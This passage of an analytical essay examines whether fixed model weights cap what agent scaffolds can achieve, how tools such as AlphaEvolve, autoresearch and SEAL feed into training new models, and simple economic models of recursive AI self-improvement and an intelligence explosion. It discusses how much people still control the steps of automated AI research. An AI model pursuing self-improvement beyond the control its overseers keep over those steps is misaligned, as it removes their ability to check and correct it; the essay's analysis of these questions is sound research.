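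Two features of the experiment could produce a decline even if there were no ceiling. The average includes tasks that the agent had already solved, which add zero to every later round. The unsolved tasks also become harder on average as the agent finishes the easy ones. In the runs with test feedback, Sonnet still had room to improve in 113 of 275 cases before the first revision but in only 49 before the third. Among those unfinished runs, the share that improved fell from 42% in the first revision to 36% in the second and 22% in the third. This decline is slower than the one in the table, and part of it may be because the remaining tasks were harder.

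The other problem is that the program stopped calling the model as soon as a task passed and filled in a perfect score for the remaining rounds, so nobody knows what the agent would have done in them. A cleaner design would use a fixed set of tasks and run all of them in every round.

For the question of frozen models, though, the biggest limitation is that the scaffold never changed. The agent revised patches with the same tools throughout, so the experiment couldn't test whether a better scaffold lets an agent do more or whether the weights impose a final limit. The choice of model did matter a great deal. Sonnet solved 85–89% of tasks and Haiku 44–49%, where a task counted as solved if the patch passed at least 60% of its tests. The kind of feedback made no detectable difference, but the experiment was much too small to detect a modest one.

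#### Human programmers slow down too

The researchers also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company, measuring how many lines each commit (a saved set of changes) added or deleted. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the amount of change declined from commit to commit. In their fitted model, each commit changed about 77% as much code as the one before.

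They then looked at 9,395 sessions from before the company's programmers used AI tools and found a similar decline, with a figure of 86%. People usually make the large changes first and tidy up afterwards, which is enough to explain the pattern in both groups. Lines of code are also a poor measure of quality. A more direct test of the theory also found no effect. If a stronger model can reach more, more of its code might be expected to survive the session, but the share that survived was about 0.55 for both Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet.

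The human comparison also weakens the case for a ceiling because a decline within one session is weak evidence of what happens over hundreds of sessions. In all the measurements here, programmers' work has tapered off within individual sessions, yet programmers also build tools that make their later sessions more productive.

#### The experiment still to run

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment that would separate these explanations, but they did not carry it out. It would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn:

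- no tools at all
- the ability to run tests
- the ability to run tests and search the code
- the ability to write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds

For each scaffold, the researchers would record the gain per round and the coverage, which is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in k attempts. Comparing coverage at the same k would show whether a scaffold lets the agent solve new tasks or only solve the same ones sooner. If the growth assumption is right, coverage should level off at a higher point with any scaffold that lets the agent solve new tasks, and only the tool-writing agent's plateau could rise during a run. If coverage were the same for every scaffold, the assumption would be wrong for those scaffolds, and an auditor who checked only the model would have missed nothing.

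### The same model under different scaffolds

Other researchers have run parts of this comparison by putting one model into several existing scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects some of the largest differences. On one leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold called SWE-Agent and 34% with a general-purpose one, while GPT-5, at its medium setting, fell from 46% to 12%. With a single standard scaffold, by contrast, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a preregistered comparison by Starace of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, in which the scaffold changed a model's score by up to 28 points.

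In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026), METR compared its simple scaffolds with two companies' coding scaffolds to check whether its own led it to underrate models, and found almost no difference. Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well in a basic loop of acting and reading the result as it did in Anthropic's Claude Code. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time. GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex came out ahead of METR's scaffold only 14.5% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus four times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) in Claude Code barely changed the estimate.

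METR's test may be slightly unfair to the commercial products, because companies design them for work with a person present. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help when there was no user to reply. Still, the developers of Claude Code and Codex had worked hard to optimise them for their own models, and METR found no resulting gain in time horizon.

Other comparisons between well-built scaffolds point the same way:

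- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks and found that the scaffold mainly changed the cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.
- *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on AI research tasks, also in three scaffolds. For each model, the best result from three tries varied by at most 0.035 between scaffolds. The average result varied by up to 0.055, so the scaffold had more effect on how consistently a model did well than on how well it could do.
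- *PolyWorkBench* (2026) found that the effect depends on the model. GLM-5.1 scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four scaffolds, while the scores of other models varied by as much as 0.225.

The results are probably mixed because a bad scaffold can easily prevent a model from using abilities it has, but it is hard for even a good scaffold to add much beyond them. Most of the large differences probably come from comparing a suitable scaffold with an unsuitable one. This would also explain why loops that start from a crude scaffold make such large gains. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) reports that a scaffold reached 40.0% on tasks not used in its development, eight times the score of its starting version, which had a "verification" step that approved everything. ELITE gained much less when it began with an established scaffold.

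Some of the reported differences may be noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed only the scaffold and saw a model's score move by up to 0.267, which is only four tasks out of 15. Rerunning one set-up unchanged moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867, or two tasks. Unequal budgets are another problem, since many scaffolds make extra calls to the model. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) cites several studies in which a scaffold's advantage disappeared once researchers compared it with simple baselines or gave the plain model the same budget for repeated attempts.

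Weaker models seem to depend more on their scaffold, according to earlier work cited in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), but stronger models may be better at building one. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* describes an experiment by Xue and Yang in which models designed their own improvement process as they worked. This worked better than fixed, human-designed procedures with a strong model, but worse with a medium one. The result fits the idea that an unchanged model limits how much its scaffold can improve, though it could equally mean that the medium model needed more attempts.

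#### What 65 scaffolds could solve together

*HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) may come closest to the missing experiment. Fan and Huang took apart several open-source scaffolds and recombined their parts into 64 new scaffolds. They then ran the new scaffolds and one of the originals, Pi, on the same 100 programming tasks with the same model. Pi solved 50 tasks and the best new scaffold solved 52. Only two of the 64 beat Pi, and 23 solved none. But 79 of the tasks were solved by at least one of the 65 scaffolds.

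Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also claim that picking the best answer from several agents can't raise the ceiling above that of the best single agent. Their proof defines an agent's ceiling as the highest quality it can reach on any task. Suppose one agent can solve only task A and another only task B. Each has a ceiling of 1, and so does the pair. But the pair can solve both tasks, provided that something can recognise the right answer. The claim is correct under their definition, but it doesn't rule out a large gain in the number of tasks solved.

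Most of the rise from 52 to 79 solved tasks came from repeated attempts, since using 65 scaffolds also meant making 65 attempts at each task. When Fan and Huang gave Pi ten attempts, it solved 72 of the tasks by itself. Two of the recombined scaffolds each solved 75 with the same number of attempts, three more than Pi. This small difference is modest evidence against the growth assumption, but only for rearrangements of existing parts. All of these scaffolds could already run tests, and none of them let the agent write new tools and keep them.

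The comparisons suggest that ordinary changes to a competent scaffold don't improve a frozen model's performance much. They don't establish the maximum performance, V*(W), because the best of a few scaffolds that people happened to build gives only a lower bound on it.

### Changing the weights when the scaffold stalls

If a frozen model limits an agent, then changing the weights should help once scaffold improvements stop. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, May 2026) presents a system that can change both the scaffold and the weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the logs of another agent's work and decides whether to rewrite that agent's scaffold or train its model, gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. Training adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, a common way to save computing power.

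They tried the system on three tasks. In LawBench, the agent had to read descriptions of Chinese criminal cases and choose the right charge from 191 possibilities. The kernel task was to write a fast chip-level routine for a calculation used in predicting protein structures. In the denoising task, the agent had to reconstruct missing values in measurements of gene activity. Higher scores are better in all three:

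| Task | Start | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold, then weights | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench, accuracy | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Kernel, speed score | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Denoising, quality score | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

The weight updates helped every time. The most striking result was for the kernel, where scaffold changes had cut the running time only to 12,483 microseconds and training then cut it to 1,017. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that scaffold changes affect how a model searches and acts, while weight updates give it knowledge of the subject that no prompt or scaffold could supply.

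The design can't support such a strong conclusion. Training always came after the scaffold changes had stalled, and there was no run with training alone, so the experiment can't show how much of the final score depended on the earlier work. The scaffold loop also never received an amount of additional computing power equal to what the training used, and it might have found further improvements with more attempts. On LawBench, the training runs earned their rewards on the 913 test cases themselves, so the 70.1% may overstate how well the agent would do on new cases.

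The denoising task gives the strongest reason to doubt that the scaffold loop had reached a ceiling. The score rose from 0.241 to 0.289 because of two lines of code that removed negative values and rounded the rest to whole numbers. This step is obvious in hindsight, since gene counts are whole numbers and can't be negative. A model that can write kernels can surely write those two lines. If they had been saved in its scaffold, the agent could have scored 0.289 with the original weights.

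The same is largely true of the other tasks. For LawBench, the trained model produced a script for classifying cases, and a script works regardless of which model wrote it. An agent with the original weights could also have scored 1.292 on the kernel task if it had found the previous record-holder's code and saved it. Training made the model much more likely to find good solutions, which is valuable, but the ceiling V*(W) is the best the original model could do with any scaffold it could build. The scaffold loop's plateaus at 50.0%, 0.120 and 0.241 show where one search stopped, and at least the last was well short of what the frozen model could have achieved.

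## How better tools lead to better models

Even if an unchanged model limits what its scaffold can achieve, better tools can help to build a new model, which can then use and improve those tools. In November 2008, long before coding agents existed, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about how far this kind of improvement could go. Their test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse.

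### Why Engelbart's tools did not take over the world

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Hanson says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when they improve the second. A text editor aids a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a chip) because programmers write the compiler in the editor, and the compiler aids the editor in turn. When such cycles are short and the help is strong, the tools can improve together quickly. Hanson thought these bursts of improvement usually ran out, and that at most three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

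Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to make better ones until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Engelbart came closer to carrying out this plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

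Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small group of AI systems to succeed where UberTool would fail.

Yudkowsky replied in his post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that Engelbart's tools helped with only a small part of the work. If Engelbart expected a word processor to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into dealing with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2%. Most of their effort goes into thinking of good sentences and arguments, and a mouse doesn't make their brains better at that.

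The same dilution applies to a whole company. If a company creates only 1% of the technology it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work speeds up that technology by only 0.5%. Further gains also shrink quickly. If a 50% gain led to another of 10% and then one of 1%, the company would end up 67% more productive (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67). Yudkowsky thought this was nowhere near enough to beat an outside world with a thousand times as many brains.

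A model that improves a training program is working on the software that will produce its successor, and the successor can work on the program in turn. Engelbart's engineers, by contrast, could not use a mouse to build a better engineer. Yudkowsky used the term "recursivity" for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. He thought it helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AI systems would build up more of an advantage than human teams with tools.

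By Yudkowsky's reasoning, a scaffold loop resembles Engelbart's laboratory, because the tools improve while the mind using them stays the same. The loop can overcome that limit only if the improved tools help build a better model. Even then, a tool can improve only the part of model-building it is used for, so its effect depends partly on how large that part is.

### Improvement without an agent that improves itself

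Yudkowsky's argument is easiest to picture with a single AI that improves itself. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, argued instead in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the direct path to an intelligence explosion is to automate AI research and development, which does not require any agent to transform itself.

Drexler starts by observing that AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better model designs and laying out chips. None of them requires an AI that can do everything. One service could write a better training algorithm, a second could train a model with it, and a third could test the result. A company would then release a fixed version. If the new model does any of those jobs better, the technology has improved recursively, although no system has changed itself. This process can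 produce agents, but Drexler sees no natural role in it for an agent that transforms itself.

The arrangement has some safety advantages. A company can test a fixed version before release, restrict what information each service receives, and use some services to criticise the work of others. Drexler also thought that people could supervise finished applications closely while basic research ran quickly with little guidance. He did not claim the result would be safe. The same services could help people build dangerous agents, and he expected ordinary harms such as criminal use and economic disruption to arrive sooner than most people thought.

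AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that a powerful service would be hard to make safe, while weak services would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent. He gave the example of writing that essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. He couldn't see how to divide that understanding between separate services. Competition might also push companies towards agents. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems free to act will be better at acting than systems that only advise, and will therefore give their owners an economic advantage.

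A more damaging objection comes from how companies have built AI since 2019. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after Drexler's report, illustrates it with invented prices. If training a separate system for each task in the economy costs $1 trillion per task, ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a company can instead train one general model for $999 billion and adapt it to each task for $1 billion, ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion. Almost everyone will then adapt the general model, so most services will descend from a few base models and may share their faults. The essay adds that having only a few large developers partly makes up for this, because they would be easier to control.

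Drexler has conceded some of this. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he writes that large language models put broad abilities into a single system, which significantly but not decisively weakens his claim that general agents would be too complex to build. He now thinks such agents are likely to be developed. He still finds that most uses of AI in AI development fit his account, because people adapt general models to narrow jobs.

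The objection makes Drexler's mechanism much less reassuring, though it doesn't refute it. At a company today, the services that write chip routines, run experiments and write training data could all be the same model with different instructions. None of these services edits itself, but a new version of the model would upgrade all three at once. How much this differs in practice from a single self-improving agent would then depend mostly on how much people control the steps in between.

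### The routes from tools to weights

There are at least four such routes. People typically keep these decisions:

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-level routines | A working routine and a program that scores replacements | A faster routine | Which routine to improve, how to test it and whether to adopt it |
| Training code | A working training program and a speed test | The same model, sooner | Which shortcuts are acceptable |
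| Training experiments | A training program, a budget and a measure of quality | Better model designs and settings | What to measure and which results to try at full scale |
| Training data | Texts or problems and a way to score the results | Practice material, then new weights | Which sources and scores to use, and whether to release the model |

#### Faster chip-level routines

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system behind the 23% kernel speed-up in the first section, is the best-documented case. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores new code. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from a database and prompts a language model to modify them. It compiles and scores the results, then adds the best correct ones to the database.

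If AlphaEvolve kept only the fastest program, its search could get stuck, so it preserves some variety. One method is to evolve several populations of programs separately. Another is to keep the best program of each kind, such as the fastest short program and the fastest long one, in case the slower of the two leads to something better.

For Gemini, AlphaEvolve worked on a kernel that multiplies large matrices (grids of numbers). A chip splits the multiplication into smaller blocks called tiles, and the best way to divide it depends on the matrices and the chip. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve evolved a general rule for choosing the tiles. It used only measurements of how fast each version ran, with no information about how the hardware worked, and its rule beat those of human experts.

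Google DeepMind (2025) put the reduction in Gemini's total training time at only 1%. The relationship between the 23% and the 1% is the one in Yudkowsky's typewriter example. If a routine takes up a fraction f of the training time and becomes s times as fast, then

time saved = f × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23, the kernel takes about 19% less time. If this saved 1% of the whole run, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of it. Even a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5%. To save more time, AlphaEvolve would have to improve other routines as well.

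People choose those targets. Alexander Novikov of DeepMind told VentureBeat, in *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, that his team looks for critical pieces where a speed-up will have the most impact. When AlphaEvolve proposed a change to a future Google AI chip, the chip's designers checked that it was correct before accepting it.

Saving people's time may matter more than the 1%. Google DeepMind reported that optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, another routine common in language models, by up to 32.5%. It did this by editing low-level instructions that engineers normally leave to a compiler. A company can therefore improve routines that it would never have paid a person to work on. OpenAI has also described how its model GPT-5.6 Sol optimised chip-level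 routines.

People still have plenty to do between runs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They designed the task, started with a small run, and checked the results on measures that AlphaEvolve had not been optimising. When those measures lagged, they worked out why before starting a larger run. They recommend the method for problems that can be expressed as one or a few numbers. It suits kernels very well, because a kernel's output is either right or wrong and its speed can be timed.

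#### Faster training code

An agent can also rewrite the training program around the kernels. Anthropic tests its models on a similar task by giving them working code that trains a small language model and asking them to make it run faster. The speed-up was about 3-fold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026.

The task is good evidence that models have become much better at this work, but poor evidence that Anthropic can now train its own models 52 times faster. A program can only become 52 times faster if it was very inefficient to begin with, and Anthropic spends so much on training that it will already have removed most of the obvious waste from its own code. The scaffold experiments also showed the largest gains from the crudest starting points.

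Results from AlphaEvolve's outside users also fit this explanation. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Schrödinger, a chemistry software company, used AlphaEvolve to make training roughly four times as fast for some of its models, which predict the forces between atoms. Google's 1% came from a training process that its specialists had tuned for years, and Schrödinger's code probably had more room for improvement. However, the fourfold figure comes from Google, which sells AlphaEvolve, and has not been independently checked.

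Speed is also a less complete measure for a training program than for a kernel. The program can finish sooner by doing less training, or by using less precise arithmetic that makes the model slightly worse. Someone has to decide how good the model must be for the speed-up to count. A slightly worse model may be acceptable in an experiment but not in the final run.

#### Automated training experiments

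The first two routes make it cheaper to train a given model, while experiments can change which model the company trains. Researchers change the model design or a training setting, run a short training session and see whether the result is better. Autoresearch and A-Evolve-Training automate this work.

The 700 nanochat experiments described earlier used autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released in March 2026. In autoresearch, an AI agent edits the training code, trains a small model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else. A person writes the agent's instructions, and the agent may not change the data or the program that measures the score.

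Autoresearch shows that a developer can use the same improvements to train a better model in the same time or an equally good model in less time. Every experiment in its loop runs for five minutes, so an improvement there means a better model. The headline result instead fixed quality at GPT-2's level, and the same improvements cut the time needed to reach it by 11%.

The 11% saving came from about 20 small changes, averaging roughly 0.6% each. Hanson thought a team could get such small insights only from a large community. An agent found these by trying 700 changes, which answers part of his objection. But nanochat is a small program with a quick test, and an experiment on a leading company's largest model can't finish in five minutes. Companies have to test ideas on small models first and then judge which ones will still work at full size. A wrong guess can waste a very expensive run.

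### How a cheaper run pays for a better model

Savings on training make the next model more capable only if the company spends them on it, for instance by running more experiments. The nanochat figures give a rough idea of what experiments can buy. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 700 experiments and about one in 35 leads to a useful change. If each experiment becomes cheaper and the success rate stays the same, the same budget goes further:

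| Cost of each experiment | Experiments | Useful changes expected |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost | 700 | 20 |
| 1% cheaper | 707 | 20.2 |
| 11% cheaper | 786 | 22.5 |
| 50% cheaper | 1,400 | 40 |

A single improvement like the Gemini kernel would therefore barely increase the number of discoveries, while halving the cost would double it. Halving the cost would take about 69 separate savings of 1%. The table overstates the gains, because the easiest improvements usually come first and the success rate would then fall.

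Savings on computing matter less when something else limits the company's progress. If it has run out of good training data or ideas worth testing, extra computing power won't help much. If the main limit is its engineers' time, a tool that cuts kernel work from weeks to days may be worth more than any savings on electricity. How much this speeds up AI research as a whole is a separate question.

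Schrödinger expected to use its savings in much this way. It said in Google's announcement that AlphaEvolve lets it work faster and explore larger chemical spaces, meaning more candidate molecules and materials. A company that develops language models has the same choice. If its rivals are trying to build the most capable model, it has a strong reason to use the savings to make its own models more capable.

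UberTool would have kept such a tool to itself, but Google is selling AlphaEvolve. In July 2026, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (2026) that anyone could use it, and they listed training large AI models among the problems it could help with. A developer that buys AlphaEvolve still has to find its own improvements, so Google keeps the benefit of the kernels it has already optimised, but it no longer has exclusive use of the tool that found them.

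### Training data that a model writes

The routes described so far affect a model's weights through lower costs or better settings. AI can also affect weights more directly, by writing the material that models learn from. In his update, Drexler called synthetic training data one of the most striking uses of AI in AI development. He also mentioned training in which one model's judgements guide another's behaviour.

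In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT describe SEAL, a method that lets a model write data for its own training. In one experiment, the model read a short passage and wrote notes on what followed from it. An inner loop then trained the model on the passage and the notes to teach it the contents, and the researchers asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text again. If the notes had led to better answers, an outer loop trained the model to write more notes like them.

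| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before it learned to write better ones | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after it learned to write better ones | 47.0% |

The model's first notes were already useful, and learning to write better ones added another seven points. By the end, the model, which has only 7 billion weights, was writing notes that helped it about as much as GPT-4.1's did. The method of improvement had itself improved, which most of the scaffold experiments did not clearly show. The case is narrow, however, because the researchers chose the passages and supplied the questions used to judge the notes. Each set of notes also needed its own small training run before it could be scored, which would be very expensive with a large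 model.

SEAL directly changes a model's weights, giving it new knowledge and a new habit of note-taking. It does not reduce the resources needed for any step. SIA, which moved to training when changes to its scaffold stopped helping, also changed weights directly, but it used the scores of attempted solutions.

Improvements to a scaffold can also carry over to the next model this way. Suppose an agent with ordinary tools solves 500 of 1,000 programming problems, and a better debugging tool raises that to 600. The company can train its next model on the correct solutions. The extra 100 problems are probably among the harder ones, and the old agent could not have supplied solutions to them. The next model may then solve some similar problems without the tool.

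The transfer is unlikely to be complete, since the small model that Gai and colleagues trained to reproduce a scaffold's work never fully matched the scaffold. But the new model can still use the scaffold, so it can start with what it learned from the old agent's solutions and use the same debugging tool on the remaining problems.

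## Whether the gains speed up further gains

A better successor model can do the next round of research faster. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how much of the research the model speeds up, and on whether its research ability improves faster than discoveries get harder to make.

### From faster coding to faster research

Suppose researchers at an AI company spend 40% of their time coding, and an agent makes the coding ten times as fast. A project that took 100 days now takes 60 days of other work and 4 days of coding:

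speed-up = 1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.56

Even if coding took no time, the overall speed-up would be only a factor of 1.67, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. The faster Gemini kernel saved so little training time for the same reason, since it sped up only one part of training.

The calculation assumes that the other work, such as waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, takes as long as before. If AI also halved that time, the project would take 34 days, a speed-up of 2.9. If the researchers instead had to spend 20 extra days checking the agent's code, the project would take 84 days, a speed-up of only 1.19.

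Researchers may also work differently once code takes little effort to write. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in a July 2026 note for METR that this probably made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

His argument depends on a limit to how much extra code can come from faster coding alone. If researchers spent half their time coding, on projects that each needed a fixed amount of code, then making coding instant would let them finish twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase means that they must be writing more code per project, perhaps to test ideas that they would once have settled by thinking.

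How much more researchers get done when they produce eight times as much code depends on how well code can replace other research work. If it is a poor replacement, coding must have become at least 23 times as fast, and the researchers get 2.75 times as much done. If it is a very good replacement, they spend nearly all their time coding, and coding needs to be only 4.2 times as fast.

The argument is weakest in assuming that researchers divide their time in the way that most advances their research. People may also write more code simply because it is easy to produce, and much of it may have little value. A commenter on Kwa's argument reports testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

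### When each gain makes the next one faster

After a speed-up of 1.56, researchers could stay at the new speed and never get any faster. The gains will speed up further gains only if better software speeds up research enough to make up for discoveries getting harder.

A simple model makes this condition exact. Let S be the level of the software and C the total amount of research that has gone into it:

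S = C^r

The exponent r measures how well research pays off. Now suppose that AI does all the research, so the amount done each month is proportional to S. To double S, the total research C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the software doing the research is now twice as good, and it gets through the work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

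2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research and takes 0.89 times as long. If r = 0.7, it needs 2.69 times as much research and takes 1.35 times as long. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes a year:

| Months needed for | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 10.7 | 12 | 16.2 |
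| Fifth doubling | 7.6 | 12 | 39 |
| Tenth doubling | 4.2 | 12 | 174 |
| All ten | 75 | 120 | 642 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as good. They take a little over six years if r = 1.2, and more than 53 years if r = 0.7. AI does all the research in both cases, so fully automating research isn't enough to make progress accelerate. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion didn't account for each improvement being harder to find than the last.

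*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves "intelligence explosion" for a case in which AI capabilities would become infinite in a finite time. The r = 1.2 column is such a case, since its doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many would fit into about nine years. No real process could do this, and something would run out first. The more important case in practice is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or the computing power used for training.

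#### Why past research is an incomplete guide

Progress in most industries has depended on steadily increasing effort. Cunningham and colleagues describe this with an elasticity, the percentage by which a 1% improvement in technology alone raises the amount of new progress per year. Growth accelerates if the elasticity is above 1, but in industries from agriculture to semiconductors it has been well below 1. They also cite studies of software and AI algorithms, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. These studies estimate that the elasticity does not exceed 1 there either, unless another feedback loop contributes.

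AI research may have such a loop. A better algorithm produces a more capable model, which then helps to find the next algorithm:

total feedback = direct feedback + (effect of algorithms on capabilities × effect of capabilities on research)

Progress accelerates if the total is more than 1. In the simple model, the direct feedback is 1 − 1/r and the AI loop adds 1. With r = 1.2, the direct feedback is 0.17, so progress would slow if the number of human researchers stayed constant. The AI loop raises the total to 1.17. With r = 0.7, the direct feedback is −0.43 and the total is 0.57. Estimates of direct feedback below 1 are therefore compatible with either accelerating or slowing progress. They show that human research has needed more and more effort, but not what would happen if effort grew as the software improved.

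Any of these elasticities could change. Cunningham and colleagues point out that progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down, like the bursts of improvement that Hanson expected to run out.

### Limited computing power

In the model, better software alone can speed up research, but an AI company also needs chips to test its ideas. If agents propose ideas twice as fast and the company has the same number of chips, many of the ideas will have to wait to be tested.

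Suppose that doubling S multiplies research speed by only 2^a, where a is less than 1 because computing power is scarce. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. With r = 1.2, the doubling times shrink only if a is greater than 0.83. At a = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the one before, so progress slows even though r is above 1.

How small *a* is depends on how well a clever researcher can make up for a lack of experiments. An agent that chose its experiments better might find one useful change in 17 attempts instead of one in 35, which would help as much as doubling the number of chips. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computation a given experiment needs. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2 on a basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But if an idea has to be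 tested on a model close to the size of the largest current one, the computation needed for the experiment grows as the models do.

Chips for experiments are only one possible bottleneck. The company also needs computing power to run its AI researchers and to train the final model, and it may lack good data. People could also slow the research if agents can do only some of the work. Many people think agents lack "taste", a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

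Money can relieve some of these shortages. A company earns more from a more capable model and can spend the income on chips and data, which adds another feedback loop. This loop can run only as fast as the company can buy chips and connect them to power, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may limit the supply.

#### A first estimate

They also tentatively estimated whether AI progress is now self-sustaining. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In their model, progress sustains itself only if each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual increase since the launch of coding agents has been 9% per point.

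If research productivity rose by a compounding 9% with each point on the index, it would be 2.4 times as high after a ten-point rise. AI would be making research much faster, but productivity would need to be about 4 times as high to keep the acceleration going without more people or chips.

The estimate is rough and depends on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues also see ample evidence that the return per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

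They also distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities. The loop needs only the abilities that help find better algorithms, so progress in these could accelerate while a model's other abilities improve at the usual pace. The loop could also stall if agents became excellent at one kind of optimisation, such as speeding up existing training code, but no better at the other kinds of discovery that research needs.

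### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic reports that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges. This figure measures code rather than research time, so we can't use it to answer either question. An engineer who dictates every function to an agent and one who lets it work alone for a week can both report that AI wrote nearly all their code, though the second has saved far more time.

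Anthropic has since published a measure closer to research. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The increase is large, but the figure measures who directs the work, not how fast it gets done. If that 26% took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with the work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude's part still takes time and supervision. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

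OpenAI said in its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

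A well-defined task has a known goal and usually a way to check the answer, but open research has neither. A small outside test suggests that this makes a big difference. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors, who knew the questions well, rejected both results. Another run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

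This looks like the bottleneck calculation in practice. With agents, the engineering took almost no human effort, but the quality of the research still depended on judgement the agents lacked. However, this evidence comes from only two papers, and both companies have since released stronger models.

#### Why speed-ups are hard to measure

The obvious way to measure a speed-up is to randomly assign people's tasks to be done with or without AI. METR began such a study of open-source programmers in August 2025, with ten people from an earlier experiment and 47 new recruits. For the new recruits, the estimated effect was 4%, too small to distinguish from zero.

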